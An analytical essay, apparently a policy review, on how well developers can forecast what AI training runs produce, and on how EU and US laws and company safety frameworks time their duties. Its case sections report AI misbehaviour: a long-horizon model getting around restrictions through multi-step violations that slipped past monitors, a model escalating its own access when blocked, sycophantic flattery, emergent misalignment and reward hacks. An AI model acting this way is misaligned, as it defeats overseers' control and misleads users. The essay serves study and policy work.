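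Patel and colleagues also used small models to rank 25 training datasets for a model with 1 billion parameters. They matched the accuracy of direct testing with about 10,000 times less compute. When they forecast accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, their error was about half that of existing methods. Their statistics are therefore useful for choosing a training recipe, but a correct ranking doesn't show whether the top-ranked model will cross a particular danger threshold.

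A different kind of forecast estimates what developers in general can achieve with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98 percent of post-trained models should fall on or below. For example, the curve for a set of hard mathematics problems is at 54 percent at 10^24 operations. They fitted curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next.

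On four of the six benchmarks, at most 4 percent of newer models beat the curve, against a target of 2 percent. In mathematics, the best scores at a given level of compute kept improving over time, so a curve based on older models could set the limit too low. Across all six benchmarks, the share of models that beat the curve missed the target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results provide little evidence about a model larger than any before it.

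### What developers can forecast

Developers can often forecast a model's average scores on known tests, even when chance partly determines which abilities it acquires. Suppose a model has an independent 30 percent chance of acquiring each of 100 abilities. It will probably acquire between 21 and 39 of them, but the developer can't tell in advance which ones. Real abilities aren't independent, because several may rely on the same data or the same attention pattern, which makes the total less predictable. Still, the example shows how a company can correctly forecast a model's overall level and be badly wrong about whether it will have a particular dangerous ability.

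The timing of a particular ability is harder to forecast, but researchers can sometimes do it if they know what has to happen inside the model first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which is closely related to the copying task that Baherwani and colleagues used. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and set an alarm to go off when an attention head began attending strongly to the previous token. The alarm typically went off 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training, before the ability appeared. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the actual time in all 15 runs held back for testing. An alarm based on training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when the ability appeared, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

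Howe also checked for false alarms by training models that couldn't acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. There were none at first, but when Howe designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The fixed delay of 975 steps between the alarm and the ability was also unreliable, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the actual delay. A proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, worked better and then passed a test on five new runs.

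This is good evidence that an abrupt ability can be predictable, but only for one simple ability with a known mechanism, in very small models. Nobody has identified a comparable early sign for an ability such as planning a cyberattack. Such a sign would also appear too late to help a developer decide whether to start a run, though it might leave time to pause one. The methods that use fine-tuning or hints could inform the decision to start, since they use small models to estimate how much training an ability will require.

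None of these methods can forecast an ability that has no test. Hints need a benchmark with solutions, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and Howe's alarm needs a known mechanism. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that people probably didn't know all the tasks that existing models could do. A developer can write more tests, but only for abilities that somebody has thought of, and a test may not measure the ability it is named after.

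The claim that loss follows a power law is falsifiable, because the loss could level off instead. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls is not falsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. This weakens the first premise of the argument for the experiment framing, that nobody can know what capabilities a run will produce. No forecast could refute that premise if it means only that something unforeseen might turn up, and it is already false if it means that nobody can forecast any capability.

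A more cautious and defensible version of the premise is that developers can't list beforehand all the capabilities that will matter for safety. Researchers can test this one model at a time by comparing the capabilities informed people expected with those found later.

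## Capability surprises in released and internal models

A capability surprise is a gap between what informed people expected a model to do and what it turned out to do, so it depends on who made the forecast and when. GPT-4.5, for instance, disappointed many outsiders but, according to OpenAI, matched the company's own projection.

We can measure a forecaster's surprise as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. An outcome she gave a 50 percent chance surprises her by 1 bit, and one she gave a 1 percent chance by about 6.6 bits. This measure doesn't work for an ability that nobody thought of, because nobody gave it a probability. Forecasts also change during training, so an early checkpoint may astonish a developer's staff even if the finished model doesn't surprise them at all.

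Surprises come in at least four kinds. A model may score well above or below the trend that earlier models set. It may have an ability that its developer never trained it for. Its developer may discover an ability or a failure only once people are using the model. A small change to training may also alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended. A result can be surprising in one of these ways but not in another. For example, an ability that nobody trained for may still fit the trend, and engineers may expect a score far above trend if they have spent months working towards it.

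### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and to develop exploits, which are working attacks that use those weaknesses. A month earlier, the company had written that its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one test, on vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the test.

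Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which help a model both repair and exploit software. If their account is accurate, this is a clear case of an ability that nobody trained for.

Mythos Preview was also very probably above trend, though the size of its lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. It fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

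Some people had seen no such leap, partly because they were looking at a different version of the model. Anthropic's partners received what Epoch AI calls the April version, but some outsiders had tested an earlier internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. A forecast of the April version based on that checkpoint would have been much too low. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, with the best models already so close to the maximum score that a better model could score only slightly higher.

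When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Harder tests appeared only later. On ExploitBench, a new benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in a widely used browser component, Mythos Preview gained full control of the component in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case with the same software around it. On ExploitGym, which has 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended vulnerability on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

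In its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the Institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The rate of complete success rose from zero to 30 percent, while the average rose by only six steps. A strict score can jump like this even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

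The AI Security Institute described this as a step up in a field where performance was already rising rapidly. It warned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether it could attack a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in this evaluation, but according to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This is another reason to record which checkpoint a test used.

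The evidence of a leap in the ability to find vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a launch programme that came with up to $100 million in usage credits. The count could therefore have risen because people suddenly searched much harder, even if the tool was no better than the last one.

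Other evidence is mixed. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. But Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, and Carlini and colleagues reported that professional reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the new model's advantage is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities matter.

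Mythos Preview was above trend outside cybersecurity too. Anthropic keeps an index of general ability that combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, includes a statement from Anthropic that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. That is roughly five months of progress. The company's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1.0 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error. This new frontier-scale model drew far less attention than Mythos Preview.

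It is hard to say how sharply the trend bent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview compares the slope of the index before and after a breakpoint. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three past models served as the breakpoint. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, so its score had large error bars.

### Whether insiders had reason to be surprised

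A sceptic could suspect that Anthropic trained the model for cyberattacks after all. Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, and an attack is much easier to check than to devise. The model could practise on a huge amount of open-source software, and a company that already tests its models for dangerous cyber skills has much of the equipment it needs. The gains also fit this suspicion, since they were largest in cybersecurity, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. More pretraining tends to improve many skills modestly, whereas a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it.

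If this is what happened, the people who designed the training had much less reason for surprise than everyone else. But this is speculation from outside the company, and it contradicts the plain meaning of what Carlini and colleagues wrote. Their word "explicitly" leaves some room, because a developer could train a model to find and repair vulnerabilities, never reward it for an attack, and still teach it most of what an attacker needs. The pattern of gains can't settle the question, since heavy training in coding could produce a similar pattern. Someone independent would have to examine the list of training tasks.

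If exploit development follows from coding and reasoning, as Anthropic says, a forecaster who expected those skills to improve had reason to expect better exploits, though perhaps not when or by how much. Anthropic attributes the general acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers and says it can't publish the details. Staff who knew about those advances could presumably have made a better forecast than anyone who had only the public trend.

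Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before staff began using the model widely on 24 February. Staff therefore expected an unusually capable model by late February, and the public learned of it in April. This does not show whether anyone at the company expected such a model before the run began, and Anthropic published no forecast from that time.

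### Failures that appeared only in use

A second case involves a model that OpenAI had not released. The company trained it to work on difficult problems by itself for very long periods, and announced in spring 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is well known in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when the company gave some of its staff access, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

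When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and reported back to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Some violations took several steps that each looked acceptable, so safeguards that judged one action at a time could miss them. The surprise was partly about capability, since earlier models had not managed to get past the restrictions, and partly about what the new model was inclined to do.

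Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If every step has a 0.1 percent chance of an unwanted action, a task of 50 steps will contain at least one about 5 percent of the time, and a task of 2,000 steps about 86 percent of the time. Testers could estimate the chance per step from many short tasks and extrapolate, but only if it stays constant. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, so the chance may rise as the task goes on, and the extrapolation would then be too low.

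OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the model doesn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, and the replays covered only the kinds of failure that staff already knew about.

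It's debatable how surprising the failures should have been. OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and a thoughtful person could have guessed that a persistent model would push against its restrictions, even though the company's tests did not cover this well enough. However, OpenAI concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests. For a developer deciding what to do before access begins, an unforeseen failure is no less dangerous because somebody might have predicted it.

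Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored internal use after the 24-hour review. The company had worried most about long tasks on networked computers, which were hard to reproduce in a test. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions rather than the final model. Late in its evaluations, Anthropic also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

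At both companies, staff discovered something important that training and the first tests had not revealed, and they found it before the public could. Someone who considers training a form of production could fairly compare this to a manufacturer catching a defect in a limited trial, but these companies had not planned to check for what they found.

### Small changes with large effects

Updates to released models can also produce surprises. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

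OpenAI had considered the update fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments to training independently, then combines them into one model. Each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

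Testing one change at a time can miss interactions between changes. Each comparison may be sound, but the combined effect of several changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Five optional changes make 32 possible models, and ten make 1,024, so a developer can't test them all. It usually tests the final combination and relies on those tests to reveal any bad interaction.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not catch the new version's sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other evidence was positive. It later called this the wrong decision and concluded that there is "no such thing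 as a 'small' launch". The outcome surprised the company more than it surprised these testers, because nobody had turned their unease into a forecast that could stop the release.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security vulnerabilities and found that the models began giving toxic and troubling answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. It didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident.

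Others have reproduced the effect with different data, including bad medical advice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists several of these replications and also describes work in which harmless material, such as outdated bird names, shifted a model's apparent identity. A developer who looked only at the subject of such data would probably not expect it to change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

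The effect is less mysterious than it first seemed. Li and colleagues forecast which questions would bring out the misbehaviour by examining the model before fine-tuning. They fed it the fine-tuning prompts, recorded the numbers inside the network and averaged them to find the centre of the training data. They then measured how far each of 822 test questions was from that centre, using

distance = 1 − cos θ

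where θ is the angle between the question's internal numbers and the average. After fine-tuning, another AI model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Questions closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning there was almost no such relationship.

Li and colleagues found that training data written as requests for advice produced significantly more misalignment than the same content written as code. The test questions also look more like requests for advice than coding tasks, which may help explain why bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code in earlier work.

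These forecasts have limits. The main correlation comes from the network layer where the relationship was strongest, and it uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. The AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.60. The method ranks questions by how badly a model will answer them, so it is most useful once somebody suspects that a dataset will cause trouble. It also appeared more than a year after the accident that prompted people to investigate.

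Some researchers question how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning produced broad misbehaviour, but that the results were very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour almost immediately, but the researchers found that this was largely due to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can register as a change in behaviour. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in very different ways.

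Developers rarely fine-tune a commercial model on only one narrow dataset, so experiments that do this may be unrealistic. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites the objection that such fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. The GPT-4o update produced a milder change in behaviour, but it is better evidence about ordinary practice because it was a real update that had passed the developer's normal checks.

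### Why surprises are hard to count

These cases show that surprises happen, but not how often. People tend to publicise surprises and ignore correct forecasts. Suppose a company makes 100 updates and 5 of them have unexpected effects. If it publicises 4 of those 5 and only 4 of the other 95, half of the updates the public hears about will be surprising, although the true rate is 5 percent. Surprises can also be underreported, because a company may keep an embarrassing failure to itself and outsiders seldom learn anything about models that stay internal.

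Companies can gain from dramatic claims, because a model that seems too dangerous to release also seems impressive. *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026), a newspaper column, recalls that OpenAI did something similar with its early model GPT-2, and concludes that Anthropic was probably partly hyping its product and partly being responsible. This incentive to exaggerate is a reason to look for independent evidence, which in this case supports the claim about developing exploits much better than the one about finding vulnerabilities.

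Striking claims also tend to prove weaker when someone checks them. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported several cases where the model seemed to have made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up on each case and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or different than staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic noted that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias, since the follow-up didn't look for contributions that staff had overlooked.

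Another problem is that once people know what happened, they can usually find a reason why it was bound to happen. It now seems obvious that a persistent model would test its restrictions, and that a model excellent at repairing software would also be good at attacking it. The only way to tell whether people expected these things is to look at what they wrote beforehand.

Forecasts exist for the field as a whole. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best score on the MMLU knowledge test to rise from 44 to 57.1 percent by the following year. It rose to 67.5 percent. Their forecast of 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems was also far too low. In a second contest, for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

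These contests are old and concerned the best model from any developer, so they are weak evidence of how well a company can forecast its own run. The errors were also all in the same direction, which makes them easier to correct than random ones. More recent methods might do better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, reports that a trend forecast made in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the models that followed. But nobody made that forecast at the time, and the method's designers already knew how the later models had performed.

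Anthropic applied a stricter check to its index by recalculating the trend for each of its past releases, using only the data available on that date. It wanted to see whether every new model at first looks like a departure from the trend. This guards against one kind of hindsight, but the results still depend on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic considers its greatest source of uncertainty.

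Existing records are too patchy to support a count of surprises. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and turned into an audit of the data. It found few systems with records of both their capabilities and the resources used to build them. Benchmarks had changed scale between versions, testing methods had changed too, and many of the results came from a few sources.

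### A record that would give a surprise rate

To calculate a surprise rate, someone would first need a complete list of training runs, including the dull ones and those that a developer abandoned. Each run would go on the list before it started. The developer would attach forecasts for a fixed set of tests, with a 90 percent interval for each, and would specify how much computing power and which tools the model could use during testing. After the run, it would report every result. The surprise rate is then

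surprise rate = results outside their intervals ÷ all forecasts

Even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90 percent intervals should miss about one result in ten, or about 4 out of 40. If 8 or more miss, the forecaster was probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would miss that many only about 4 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, so they should come from 40 different runs, because forecasts for 40 tests of one model would tend to miss together.

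Since surprise depends on the observer, the record should include forecasts from outsiders as well as from the developer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that surveys the same experts repeatedly, so researchers can track how each expert's views change. Such a panel could also forecast particular runs. If its members were often surprised and the developer rarely was, the problem would be secrecy rather than unpredictability. Developers could also update their forecasts at agreed checkpoints, which would show how early in a run they could predict a result like Mythos Preview.

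Abilities that nobody thought to test for need a separate count. Before the run, the developer would list the safety-relevant capabilities and failures it considered possible. For a year afterwards, it would record what its staff and users discovered, and an independent reviewer would judge how many of those discoveries were missing from the original list. The list would have to be specific, because an entry like "better at coding" could cover almost anything that Mythos Preview did. The reviewer would also need to know how much each model had been used, because wider use gives people more chances to discover something.

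A developer concerned that publishing a forecast would reveal too much to competitors could publish a cryptographic hash of it before a run and the forecast itself a year later. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can calculate from the full text but that doesn't reveal it. Once theוforecast is published, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. Carlini and colleagues used this method for descriptions of vulnerabilities that software makers hadn't yet patched. The developer would have to reveal every forecast it had registered, because otherwise it could register several and show only the one that came true.

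## What company frameworks and laws assume about training

Laws and company policies rarely call training an experiment or production, but they must specify when a developer's duties begin and what triggers them. Developers need precautions in place before a run starts if nobody can know what it will produce, but if training is production, most checks can wait until the model is finished, as long as someone can tell early which models need them.

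### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and works largely like a product-safety law. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they go on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

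Read by themselves, these exclusions leave the training of a commercial model unregulated until its release. In medicine, calling something research means that a committee reviews it first, but in product law it means that the rules don't apply yet, which is the opposite of what supporters of the experiment framing expect. Product law protects buyers and users, and an unreleased product has none. That reasoning makes sense for a simple product such as a kettle, but less so for a model that can get around restrictions on its developer's own network, as OpenAI's long-running model did before anyone outside the company had used it.

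Other parts of the Act apply much earlier. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets this condition or after it becomes known that it will. The Act requires notice this early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold (Recital 112, in the Act's preamble).

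At six operations per parameter per token, a network with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. If each chip does 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 33 days to perform them. A developer has to settle these quantities before it can book the computers.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run. Smaller experimental runs come before the lifecycle, and everything the provider does to the model after the large run is part of it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large run begins, and accepts estimates accurate to within about 30 percent. The lifecycle's starting point is close to the production framing's view that experimenting is over when the flagship run starts, but in the guidelines it is also when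 regulation begins.

The exclusions and the early duties are compatible if the duties apply only to models intended for the market. A developer that plans to sell its model then has duties from the start of pretraining, but may have very few if it never sells the model. Under Recital 97, the duties for models also do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

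It is unclear whether the exception covers a model like the one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily used the unreleased Model 2 to write software and generate training data. If that work is essential to the products Anthropic sells, the exception doesn't cover it, but a company could argue that it isn't essential.

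The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter combines forecasts with measurements. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. During development they run light tests at trigger points set in advance, for instance by time, training compute or stage of development. Fuller evaluations include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

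The Code also has a stop rule, under which signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This rule comes closer to treating training as an experiment than anything in the Act itself, although each company decides what counts as acceptable. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

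### American laws and bills

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have imposed requirements on AI developers before training began, but it did not become law. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, with the developer estimating the cost from cloud prices at the start. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included the conditions for a shutdown. Before using the model for anything but training, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm.

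Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection concerns the bill's forecast of which models would be dangerous, not its requirement that developers prepare early.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and moves most of the duties to a later stage. Its definition of a frontier developer still includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, along with anyone who has already trained one that large. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover the developer's review of its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside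 the company, but no one has to approve the start of a training run.

SB 53 applies to unreleased models in two ways. Developers have to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They also have to report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could do that during a training run, but the duty to report begins only once someone notices the deception, so it relies on measurement even more than a release test does.

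New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A flagship training run could begin and end between two annual audits, which are better suited to a factory with steady procedures.

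Proposals in Congress for approval and inspection go further. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to measure the current model and forecast the next one, because the growth would already have happened by the time they could measure the next model.

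| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Earliest duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notification, before or during training | Forecast of compute, then tests |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Security, shutdown and a safety protocol, before training | Forecast of compute and cost |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework, once training has begun | Intended compute, then the developer's own assessments |
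| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published framework | Developer's size, then incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Continuing duties with a yearly audit | Inspection of the developer |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval, before release | Measurement of the finished model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly during training | Measurement, and a forecast if officials limit growth |

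### Compute thresholds as forecasts

A compute threshold in law is based on a forecast that models trained with more than a certain number of operations are likely to have capabilities that matter for public safety. Legislators attach duties to that number so that the duties apply before the capabilities appear. This reliance on a forecast is especially clear in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report planned training as well as training under way, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

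Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in 2024, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can quantify it early in a model's life, and that outsiders can verify it. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. No other measure they considered had as many of these advantages. A benchmark score, for instance, is a better guide to what a model can do, but developers can't get one until they have a model to test.

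They wanted to use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and a risk assessment, and the results should determine the safeguards. Used this way, a threshold predicts only that a model deserves attention, not what it will be able to do. Someone who thinks capabilities are unpredictable can therefore also support compute thresholds, since the largest runs go furthest beyond anyone's experience.

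The most serious objection today is that post-training has weakened the link between training compute and capability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models and found that most improved performance on relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Applying the techniques typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

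Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a third of the EU threshold. If post-training is worth a factor of five in compute, the model performs like an unimproved one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 6 × 10^25 if the factor is twenty. The EU and California both count post-training compute, but the techniques use so little that counting it barely raises the total. Compute at the time of use, another growing source of gains, generally isn't counted.

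The EU has two partial remedies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. Both remedies rely on measuring the model's abilities rather than forecasting them, so they work only after the model has developed those abilities. A regulator could lower the threshold instead, but the rules would then cover many harmless models.

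### When companies test

The first safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more closely tied to training runs than most laws are. Each used effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a run using it has twice the effective compute of an older run with the same number of operations. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

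These intervals rested on a forecast of how capability would grow with compute. Anthropic aimed to set its warning level low enough that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to get from there to the dangerous level. A model that just missed the warning level at one test would have at most four times as much by the next, so it should still be below the dangerous level. This works if capability rises smoothly with compute. If an ability appears abruptly, as in the small models that differed only in their random seeds, a model could pass both levels between two tests.

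The later frameworks rely less on compute and more on launches, dates and judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 version focuses on models it plans to release and on important changes to how people can use them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version provides for regular tests, with an alert threshold below each dangerous level, and for tests of any model that might be far more capable than its predecessors. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July centres on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models and, according to SiliconANGLE, come out every three to six months.

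Legal compliance documents can be narrower still. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. This scope largely follows the distinction in SB 53. OpenAI has a separate Preparedness Framework for its broader internal practice.

Much of the checking during training happens outside these published triggers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one check before reinforcement learning and another during it. Beforehand, the company examined its training environments, the tasks in which a model earns rewards. It looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task, and for instructions that conflicted with what the environment rewarded. In a separate evaluation, it looked for environments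 that might teach a model to seek power, checking whether they rewarded goals that extended far beyond the task and whether gaining resources or influence would help earn a high reward. No environment scored highly on these criteria, and a manual review of the highest scorers found nothing concerning.

Like a manufacturer's inspection of raw materials, this process can miss defects. Anthropic found and fixed many faulty environments, but some were still used in training, and it had not quantified how well the process worked. It also monitored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning to catch what the inspection had missed, and found, among other things, that the model sometimes escalated its own access when blocked. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes as well. It did not think they posed significant risks with this model,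 but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

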